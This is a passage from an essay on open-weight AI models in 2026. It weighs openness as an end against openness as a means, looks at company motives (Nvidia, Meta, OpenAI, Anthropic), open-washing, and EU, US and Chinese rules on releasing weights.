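Testing a model before release gives the developer a chance to reconsider, though it doesn't make the model safer by itself. OpenAI had that chance with gpt-oss because it tested the model internally before release. The British and American institutes published their results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. That was enough time to warn people, but hardly enough to retrain a model. The institutes also had no power to delay the release. Whether governments should have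 that power is for legislators to decide.

Many experts favour staged release, in which a model starts out closed and becomes more widely available as evidence of its safety accumulates. Z.ai tried a short version with GLM-5.3. On 14 August it gave access to selected partners and said the public would have to wait about two weeks while it finished its security checks. Baptista and Chen quote a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

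The eleven-day delay was very short. Z.ai had said it would offer the most sensitive hacking functions only to verified users, but Anthropic's tests show that the public weights retained considerable hacking ability, and their safeguards were still easy to bypass. The delay would have been more useful if the partners had had months to repair their software, or if Z.ai had been willing to withhold the weights after a bad result.

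All these methods depend on what other developers do. If ten laboratories filter their data and an eleventh publishes an equally capable model without filtering, attackers will use the eleventh. Anthropic accepts in its statement that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because a pandemic would threaten China too.

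### When a model is shown to be dangerous

Nearly everyone in this dispute treats openness as a means rather than a goal in itself. Hugging Face recommends that defenders use models they control, because these still work when closed models refuse a request. Amodei opposes releasing dangerous models openly because people might misuse them. He would have no reason left for this objection if tests showed that open weights prevented far more attacks than they enabled, while Hugging Face would have to weigh its own experience against the wider harm if the result were the opposite.

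Someone who values openness as an end can accept the same evidence and still has to decide how to respond to it. The simplest response is to keep a dangerous model closed and regard that as a real loss. They then have a reason to minimise the loss by publishing a filtered version, sharing the safety findings, or releasing the full weights once defences are ready.

People who value openness as an end in itself can also answer that this end never included releasing dangerous weights. This answer is easier for those who value shared knowledge, as Merton's scientists did, because they can publish what they learned from building a model and withhold the model itself. Those who value users' freedom would find it harder to give, since the freedoms they claim include running a program for any purpose. They would have to say that this freedom stops where its use puts others in serious danger.

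A few people might insist on publishing weights whatever the harm. Their position is consistent, but the harm falls on others. A school that chooses a slightly worse open tutor accepts the disadvantage for its own pupils, whereas people who die in a pandemic never accepted the risk. They also lose far more control over their lives than anyone loses by having to use a closed model. Someone who values openness because it protects people's independence can't easily ignore that loss.

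With the invented figures, publishing the model adds $40 million of harm in the starting case. Someone who cares only about these results would keep the model closed, while someone who values openness for itself might think the freedom justifies that harm. In the case with a small chance of a pandemic, the expected harm is about a hundred times as large, and most people who would accept the first harm would not accept the second. A person who values openness as an end has to say where between those two figures the harm to others becomes too great.

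## Backing openness and backing companies

A person can want AI developers to share work that others can download, study and change, without caring how well any particular developer does. Someone who supports a company because they want it to do well also supports openness as long as the company keeps publishing its work, but companies often stop publishing.

Backing openness is easy to confuse with backing companies, because openness depends on someone choosing to release their work. In 2026 a handful of firms, mostly Chinese, made nearly all the strongest open-weight models, so a law against those firms' models would have had much the same effect as a law against open weights. Companies also tend to present their interests as principles, and their rivals tend to dismiss any appeal to principle as marketing.

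Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew the distinction in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 had convinced many people that China was overtaking the United States in AI. He posted that they were misreading the event and that open models were surpassing proprietary ones. DeepSeek had built on open work, including Meta's PyTorch and Llama, and because it published its own results, everyone else could build on those.

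LeCun was right that the benefits of R1 didn't stay in China, since any American firm could download it and sell access to it the same day. But R1 had roughly matched OpenAI's o1, not surpassed it, and the best closed models were still ahead almost two years later. R1's release could also be a success for both open models and China, because DeepSeek kept the engineers and the experience. And LeCun worked for Meta, which had published Llama, so his interpretation favored his employer.

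### From Kimi K3 to a threatened ban

The largest dispute about open models so far involved the same confusion. It began on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. On its Kimi site, the company promised to release the weights for download by 27 July and admitted that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. AI-related shares fell anyway, according to WAM's *China's Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026). The next day, President Xi Jinping presented China as the champion of openness at a conference in Shanghai.

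On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the US government were again considering ways to keep Chinese models out. Officials had looked at four measures in 2025:

- adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence
- a security warning to discourage American companies from using Chinese models
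- an executive order making American hosts of Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for breaches
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models

Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had blocked all four, but some of those colleagues had since left. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, publicly accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

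Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes how officials who accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model that week were careful not to blame open weights. They treated ordinary distillation as legitimate and large-scale covert copying as theft. That approach would punish a company for covert copying whether or not it published the resulting model.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* in his first post on X on 24 July. The copy Nvidia published has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Most of them did not sell access to a closed frontier model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) said that none did, but Microsoft sold OpenAI's closed models through its cloud service.

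Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. Amazon and the rival chipmakers AMD and Intel appear on the longer list attached to the copy of NVIDIA's letter that Microsoft hosts. *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reports that the letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

Moonshot released K3's weights on Monday 27 July, as promised. Late that night Anthropic, which had not signed, published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

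The New York Times nevertheless reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The report and the denial can both be true, because Amodei publicly supports stricter chip controls and action against distillation, which would restrict Chinese developers without banning anyone's weights. The report is more awkward for OpenAI, which had signed a letter warning against premature restrictions on open models. However, the report relies on unnamed officials, and OpenAI was in a copyright lawsuit with the newspaper.

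The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the Times, reports that US officials had discussed sanctions and even barring American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese developers of open models, but turned to making American models more competitive after the industry objected. By mid-October the US government had put no Chinese developer of open weights on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

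It restricted computing power instead. Since 19 November, certain overseas data centres have needed permission to provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that losing all such access could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. Americans can still download Kimi K3 but may wait longer for its successor.

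### What the letter and the statement dispute

News coverage set the letter and Amodei's statement against each other, but the texts agree on a good deal.

| Question | The letter's signatories | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Do open weights widen access and give customers control? | Yes | Yes |
| Do they strengthen competition? | Yes | Yes, "at least for some use cases" |
| Should governments prohibit them? | No | No |
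| Can a developer recall them? | No, and this is a real risk | No, and this can make them riskier than closed models |
| How should the law treat distillation? | Target unlawful extraction, not the technique | Target industrial-scale operations |
| Does openness improve safeguards? | Yes, because more people can test and strengthen a model | Not necessarily |
| Does wide access favour defenders? | Yes | Not necessarily, and perhaps the opposite |
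| When should restrictions apply? | After "real and demonstrated harms" | After mandatory tests, before release |
| Should China get advanced chips? | Not discussed | No |

The most important disagreement is about when danger must be shown. The signatories want protections to follow demonstrated harm. That can be too late for open weights because, as the signatories accept, a developer can't take a released model back. Amodei's tests would come early enough, but whoever sets the pass mark could keep a harmless model off the market. Anthropic would reduce that problem by exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and by applying the same tests to closed models.

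The two texts also have different subjects. The signatories discuss the American economy and never mention China, although the best open models at the time were Chinese. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks whether that model has open weights is irrelevant to this danger. The most dangerous model might be a secret one that only an army can use. His second fear is misuse, and openness does matter there.

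The letter supports openness almost entirely as a means to competition, security, prosperity or American leadership. Its argument about customer control comes closest to supporting openness for its own sake, but even there the signatories mainly want businesses to keep the value they create. Someone who signed for these reasons should change their mind if closed models served the same goals better.

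### What each company stands to gain

Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI models run. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Open models also bring Nvidia better customers, such as hospitals and regional cloud companies, which have no chips of their own to use instead. Google and Amazon, by contrast, design their own AI chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend less on Nvidia.

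The signatories write that open weights create rivalry in chips as well as models. Nvidia does less to encourage rivalry in chips. Programmers use its CUDA software to program its chips, and years of code written for CUDA make it expensive to switch to another company's chips. Nvidia keeps the core of CUDA closed, and its licence forbids reverse engineering the output of the CUDA tools to run it on other makers' chips. It does publish other software and the weights of its Nemotron models, and both help to sell its chips.

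Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. In his 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so releasing Llama didn't undercut its revenue the way it would for a closed developer. He added that this is one reason closed developers lobby against open source. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* reproduces the passage.

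Anthropic sells access to closed models, often at premium prices, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Free models that are nearly as good threaten both its sales and the share offering. A ban on Chinese open weights would have removed some of its cheapest competitors, so Amodei was arguing against a measure that would have helped his company. But the measures he supports would help it too. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites an interviewee who said that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was behind schedule in November, partly because of safeguards against distillation.

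OpenAI has the same interest in selling closed access, but Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests why it might still oppose a ban on Chinese models. The government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had to work closely with officials before it could launch GPT-5.6 Sol. If the government can ban Chinese models, it may find it easier to ban American ones later.

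Other signatories have mixed interests. Amazon and Google rent out computers that run open models, which gives them a reason to sign, but both also own part of Anthropic. Replit, which builds its coding service on other companies' models, wants cheaper ones.

### Why an interest doesn't refute an argument

Forlini concludes that she isn't "buying what any of these guys are saying", because everyone who weighed in had a business reason to. That is a sensible reason to doubt their sincerity, but it doesn't show whether they are correct. Nvidia would profit whether or not open weights helped defenders. To find out whether they do, people have to look at cases such as the break-in at Hugging Face, where the facts don't depend on who cites them.

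An interest matters more when people have to take a company's word for something. Suppose Nvidia would say that open weights improve security with a probability of 95% if they did and 90% if they didn't. Someone who starts out undecided, at 50%, should move only to 51% on hearing Nvidia say it:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51

A statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a closed developer would call a ban on its free competitors useless if the ban really was useless, and only a 5% chance if the ban would work. The same undecided listener should now be 89% confident that the ban is useless (0.40 ÷ 0.45). These probabilities are invented, and the 89% is sensitive to them. Amodei wrote under heavy public pressure to reject a ban. If that pressure raised the 5% to 20%, the listener should be only 67% confident.

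Neither calculation applies to an argument that people can check for themselves, such as the claim that a hospital with its own copy of a model doesn't need the developer's permission to use it. But outsiders can't fully verify how many fraudulent accounts Anthropic found, so the company's interest is a good reason to want independent evidence about distillation.

Interests can also determine which arguments the public hears. Scott compares the letter with *Pacing the Frontier*, the petition from AI company employees, and argues that both leave corporate power unquestioned. The letter would spread AI models throughout society, while the petition could let a few companies define the dangers and write the rules. The companies on both sides can afford to publicise their views, but people who want public ownership, or less AI, mostly can't. A choice between the two documents leaves out many possible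 policies, though that doesn't make either document wrong.

### OpenAI's changes of course

When OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015, its founders presented their promise to publish research and share patents as part of a larger aim to benefit "humanity as a whole". Readers could reasonably have taken this openness as a permanent commitment, especially given the organization's name.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its research director, had a different understanding. In an email to the other founders on 2 January 2016, he wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was right in the short term, and perhaps the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Elon Musk,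 another founder, replied "Yup".

The email is unusually direct evidence that, within a month of the announcement, some of the founders saw openness as a means to an end. In it, Sutskever also gave a reason beyond self-interest for becoming less open. He worried that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Bostrom later warned that a developer known to be planning to become less open could not reassure its rivals by sharing. OpenAI avoided this problem because outsiders didn't know about its plan. It published the email only in March 2024, while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk.

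In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but at first released only a version about a twelfth of that size. It feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news and spam. It released larger versions over the next nine months and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI seems to have treated openness as the default, since it held the model back because of a particular danger and published it when the danger didn't appear.

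In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API instead of repeating the process. It said that an API made misuse easier to stop and that the income would pay for research. When it launched GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld even the model's size, citing competition and safety.

OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to close its strongest models, so the decision to close them doesn't show which mattered more. Its treatment of old models is more informative. By the summer of 2025, anyone could download models far better than GPT-3, so GPT-3's weights could do little new harm and had little commercial value. OpenAI still hadn't published them. It may have had other reasons, such as lawsuits over its training data, but a company that valued openness for its own sake would have had a reason to try to release them.

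On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a Reddit Q&A that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing strategy wasn't the highest priority. The timing and the qualifications fit a commercial judgement better than the moral one the phrase suggests.

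OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a permissive open source licence. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger, closed model. Whatever OpenAI's motive, people who wanted an open model got a good one. But OpenAI's whole record can be explained without assuming that it valued openness as an end, and the reasoning in Sutskever's email explains most of it.

### Meta's changes of course

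Zuckerberg's 2024 essay argued that openness would be good for both the world and Meta. His reasons for Meta were unusually specific. Meta reaches most of its users through Apple's and Google's phones, and Zuckerberg resented Apple's fees and its power to block features. He didn't want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. Entrepreneur put this grievance in its headline, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*.

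A company's wish to be independent of a supplier resembles the free software movement's case for users' freedom, but the company wants independence for itself. Meta could have gained that by training its own models and keeping them private. It shared them because it expected other people's tools and improvements to make Llama cheaper and better, and because sharing cost it little.

Zuckerberg had never promised to publish everything. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source because of new risks from superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model and gave outside developers access only through a private preview for selected partners. According to Fortune (2026), this made it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open later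 versions.

The reasons in the 2024 essay help explain this change. Releasing Llama cost Meta little because it didn't sell access to models. By 2026 Meta was spending heavily to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic and had begun to offer its own model through an API, so it could lose customers by giving the weights away.

Meta partly reversed itself about four months later. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier. In a long essay published the same day, Zuckerberg called open models a positive force against centralisation and said restricting them would be a mistake, but he committed Meta to releasing only "some", as Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes him. He also promised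 to let Meta's independent board approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, the analyst Patience (2026) interprets the release as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that Meta doesn't control. That is close to what Zuckerberg wanted in 2024. It also suited his competition with OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which offered this with its best models at the time.

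Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, 66 days after the promise. It has 816 billion weights, and Meta called it the most capable American open-weight model so far. The Indian Express pointed out that three Chinese open models scored higher on a test of coding in a computer terminal. ETV Bharat reported in *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) that Meta had announced two new closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, three days before the release. Meta said they rivalled the best versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

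Meta, like OpenAI in 2025, published a strong model and kept a stronger one closed in the same week. Someone who valued openness for itself might do this if the stronger model were dangerous. But the strongest model is usually also the most profitable, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta acted out of caution or for profit. An independent board could help if it published its reasons each time Meta kept a model closed.

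### Open-washing

Companies that gain from a reputation for openness have a reason to exaggerate how open they are. Critics call this open-washing, by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how good it is for the environment. An open-washed model gives users fewer freedoms, or access to fewer of its parts, than its developer's description suggests.

Meta's Llama 2 is the standard example. Meta called it open source when it published the weights in July 2023, but the Open Source Initiative disagreed because Meta restricted how people could use it. The licence forbade using Llama 2 to improve other language models and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. Only a few companies could reach that limit, and they were Meta's largest competitors.

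Muse Glimmer has no such restrictions. Willison, who calls the older Llama licences "janky", welcomed its clean Apache 2.0 licence in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026). But an open source licence on the weights isn't enough to make a model open source AI, which also depends on the code and data. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls Glimmer open source and mentions that Meta distilled it from Muse. Outsiders couldn't repeat the distillation while Muse's weights were closed.

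Developers can also claim credit for openness before they share a model. Moonshot described Kimi K3 as an open model on 16 July, when people could use it only as a service, and shared the model as promised eleven days later. A developer that kept delaying would have a reputation for openness without ever sharing its model.

Loose use of the term "open source" causes harm when someone relies on it, even when it isn't meant to deceive. A start-up may build a product that the licence doesn't allow, or a researcher may choose a model expecting to examine its training data. Open-washing also takes credit away from developers such as Ai2 that do publish their data and code. A precise one-line description, such as "open weights under Apache 2.0, training data withheld", avoids the problem.

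### Four checks on a supporter of openness

Four checks help distinguish support for openness from support for a company. They are a rough tool made for this comparison, not an established test.

- **What or who:** Does the supporter define the policy by what developers share, or by which developers share it?
- **Own market:** Does the supporter accept openness in the product it makes its money from?
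- **Different beneficiary:** Would the support survive if a rival gained most from it?
- **Changed position:** Did the support survive a change in the supporter's own circumstances?

| Supporter or critic | What or who | Own market | Different beneficiary | Changed position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | What: the letter covers open weights in general | Mostly no: CUDA's core is closed | Partly: Huang defends American use of Chinese models, but these also create demand for Nvidia chips | Untested: open models have helped it throughout |
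| Meta | Mostly what, with an appeal to American leadership | No: its advertising systems and strongest models are closed | On paper: it opposed restrictions while Chinese models led | No, then partly: it closed Muse Spark and later opened a version |
| OpenAI | What, in the letter it signed | Partly: gpt-oss is open, its strongest models are closed | Doubtful, if reports of its lobbying are right | No: it closed its best models as they became valuable |
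| Anthropic | What for safety tests, who for chip controls | No: it sells closed access | It opposed a ban that would have hurt its rivals | Little to test: it has always kept Claude closed |
| Mozilla | What | Yes: anyone can copy and change its Firefox browser | Probably: it campaigns for open models although most leading ones are Chinese | Largely untested: it has been open since it began |

Mozilla does best on the checks, but they are easier for it to pass. It has no frontier model to give away, and it earns most of its money from search companies, chiefly Google, that pay for a place in Firefox. Its origin is also a reason for caution, because the browser company Netscape was losing its market to Microsoft when it opened its code in 1998, creating the Mozilla project.

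Anthropic's row should be read differently because the company doesn't claim to support open weights at the frontier, though it does claim that safety rules should apply to everyone. Yet Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* recounts that before the June 2026 export-control order took Fable and Mythos offline, the White House had raised a security vulnerability and Anthropic had disputed how serious it was. A company can support oversight and still think officials have made a mistake, but the episode shows why it would be unwise to let developers judge their own test results.

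Competition from Huawei may become the most revealing test of why Nvidia supports openness. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei to build systems on its chips. If the best Chinese open models came to run better on those chips than on Nvidia's, defending Americans' access to the models could cost Nvidia sales. If Huang defended it anyway, that would be much better evidence than his current support that he values openness apart from what it does for Nvidia.

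Whether a company passes the four checks doesn't determine whether the policy it recommends is good. The checks are more useful for predicting what a supporter will do next. OpenAI, Meta and Netscape all opened something when it suited their market position, and OpenAI and Meta kept their best work closed when that suited them better. Chinese developers may do the same. Alibaba has already released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, after Beijing proposed export limits on AI with dangerous hacking abilities, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

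A government that had given Meta a five-year grant in 2024 for being an open developer would have been funding a closed flagship model by April 2026. If the government had instead paid for each open release, with conditions on the licence, the data and the safety tests, it would have stopped paying when Meta stopped making those releases.

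## What laws and governments treat openness as being for

Few governments have said whether they value openness for itself or for its results, but their policies offer a clue. Officials who favour open models usually give a reason and have to decide when to stop favouring them. If they stop when openness no longer serves some other goal, they probably valued openness as a means to that goal.

### The European Union's exemption

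Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has covered general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Open models get a partial exemption.

| Developer's duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
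| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

EU law treats a model as open source if its developer publishes the weights and describes the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The developer can keep the training code and data private, although the Open Source Initiative would require more before calling the model open source. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence fails if it forbids commercial use or sets conditions based on the number of users, as Meta's Llama licences did.

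EU lawmakers explained the exemption in the Act's preamble. They expected open models to help research, innovation and economic growth, and thought that publishing the weights and architecture already made a model highly transparent. But the weights don't show what data the developer trained the model on or whether the developer respected copyright, so the two duties about data still apply.

The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, meaning very capable models that could do serious harm across the EU. Regulators presume this risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the developer can contest that. A strong model's weights are just as visible as a weak one's, so transparency alone can't explain the cut-off. The lawmakers also wrote that regulators especially need early notice of powerful models that developers plan to release openly, because making these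 models comply may be harder after release.

Developers also lose the exemption if they charge for the model or make money from it in certain other ways, such as taking users' personal data in return. Posting the model on a public site doesn't count as selling it, and the Commission's guidelines allow for optional paid extras. The lawmakers gave no explicit reason for this limit, but they probably wanted to help people who share their work and avoid giving a paid product an advantage over its closed rivals. Stallman would find the limit strange, since "free" in free software has never referred to price. A customer who buys a model with full rights to run, change and share it has as much freedom as someone who got it for nothing.

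The Act has a separate exemption for open AI systems, meaning finished applications, but it doesn't cover prohibited practices or high-risk uses such as hiring. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would mostly delay deadlines for high-risk systems and reduce paperwork for smaller firms. It did not propose changing the exemption for open models.

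### American federal policy

In July 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. The agency had too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, so it made openness the default. It proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if the risk became large enough. CEPA's *Curbing Code* notes that the agency wanted to keep the power to restrict exports in case hostile countries exploited open models.

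The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more favorable to open models and gave more specific reasons. Start-ups can build on an open model without depending on its developer, and businesses and agencies can use one on data too sensitive to send to a supplier. Researchers need model weights for rigorous experiments. The plan also said open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become worldwide standards, and it called for the leading ones to be based on American values. It left developers free to choose whether to publish their models, and proposed making it easier for researchers and start-ups to get computing power.

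By 2026, AI models' hacking ability had made officials more cautious about new models in general. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies would give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* said officials told American companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that the government's tests would not cover open-weight models, even Chinese ones. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported an exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

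The official text might explain the decision, but the White House still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open source AI had a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. A simpler reason may also have been that Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer their models to the American government, and a summit with President Xi was less than two months away.

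The programme is voluntary, so the exemption frees nobody from a legal duty, but it is almost the reverse of the European approach. EU lawmakers impose more requirements on open models once they become powerful, partly because nobody can recall them. American officials seem to have excluded from their tests the models for which a warning before release would matter most.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill considered in Congress, has a narrower purpose. It would direct the Commerce Department to identify barriers to the use of American open models and help remove them. The department would also publish assessments of censorship, security and safeguards in models from "foreign adversaries", and compare those models with American ones on cost and performance. The bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026 and went to the full committee (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe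 Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026).

Under the bill, only models that "U.S. persons" develop and release would qualify for support. Switzerland's Apertus would not qualify even though its training data is open, while an American model with published weights and secret training data might. The definition could also be hard to apply because, as the Manhattan Institute points out, some of the largest American open releases of 2026 build on Chinese models. The bill treats openness as a means to its sponsor's goal of America winning the AI race.

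### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, don't distinguish open models from closed ones. Both require the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing its weights. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Supporters of open models had fought that requirement, and SB 53 has no similar one.

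The same rule can still affect companies differently. A company that hosts its own model can see many of the incidents it has to report, while one that has published its model's weights may never hear of them.

The laws also apply only to developers of very large models. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 by October 2026, which is a fifth of California's threshold but twice the EU's. A Chinese developer that published such a model could therefore lose its European exemption without coming under SB 53.

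### Why China encouraged open release

Chinese companies had their own reasons to publish weights. They were catching up with better-known American rivals, and ChinaTalk argues that openness won them trust and users worldwide at the cost of revenue. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* concludes that government support also contributed substantially to their success, but wasn't the only cause and might not continue.

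The Chinese state benefits when foreigners use Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads developers to improve the models, and the improvements attract more users. Luong thinks this strengthens Chinese industry as a whole, not just its AI laboratories.

Openness also serves Chinese diplomacy. In his July speech in Shanghai, Xi called open source AI a "historic opportunity", offered to help developing countries build their AI capabilities, and presented China as a provider of public goods. A day earlier, 29 countries had founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in the city. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* says openness became explicit state policy with Xi's speech. It adds that Xi linked openness to AI's move into the physical world,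 where China's factories and robot makers are strongest.

### China's draft export controls

Nine days before that speech, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry was talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. People had predicted a Chinese crackdown since DeepSeek's R1, but Webster (2026) wrote in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that "the open releases have kept coming".

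On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export-control list. They would prohibit exports of some, such as tools that generate malicious code to attack critical infrastructure. Others would need a licence, including the weights and unpublished core technology of any large model that meets at least one of these conditions:

- it took at least 10^26 operations to train
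- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety

Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters by then, and Alibaba had announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A laboratory could avoid the size condition by making a slightly smaller model. The third condition would be harder to avoid, because the ministries haven't said whose rankings count.

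China's commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and keep dangerous tools away from attackers, while still encouraging openness. In answers to journalists, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), it promised that open releases would get automatic export licences almost as soon as developers applied. Technology that is already public would need no licence.

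Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether automatic licences will be mere paperwork or a new way to control open source AI. They could easily be both, because a developer that has to apply tells the ministry about a release in advance, and the ministry could later decide that certain models no longer qualify for automatic approval. It could then stop the weights from being released at all, unlike a foreign government that bans a model after release.

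So far the evidence is mixed. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that exporters have had to register since the day of the announcement, although the wider controls are only a draft. Within a week, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. But Alibaba kept its newest flagship's weights private, and Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their latest models' hacking abilities before release.

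In an October article, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS described the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open-weight models. The shift is not certain, and Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes a middle course in which developers can still publish basic models freely, officials review frontier models, and the most sensitive models stay in China.

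The top-ten condition is the best evidence of what the state wants from openness, because a model can meet it by being popular or cheap to train, without being dangerous. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on large models as mainly protecting intellectual property. Open release helped Chinese companies while they were behind, and the state would have less use for it if they led.

### Relying on another country's open models

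The export-control order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 gave other countries a reason to want open models. The order required a licence before any foreigner, even one living in the United States, could use either model, and Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

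Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, says this was no coincidence and that both were presenting themselves as a way to escape American control. But they must have built the models well before the order, so the order can only have affected when and how they announced them.

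China's draft shows the limits of that escape, because a country that keeps its old Chinese model still depends on Beijing for the next one. If the open releases stopped and closed models kept improving at the pace that Mozilla estimates, their lead would grow like this:

| Time since the last open release | Closed models handle tasks how many times as long |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 3.7 |
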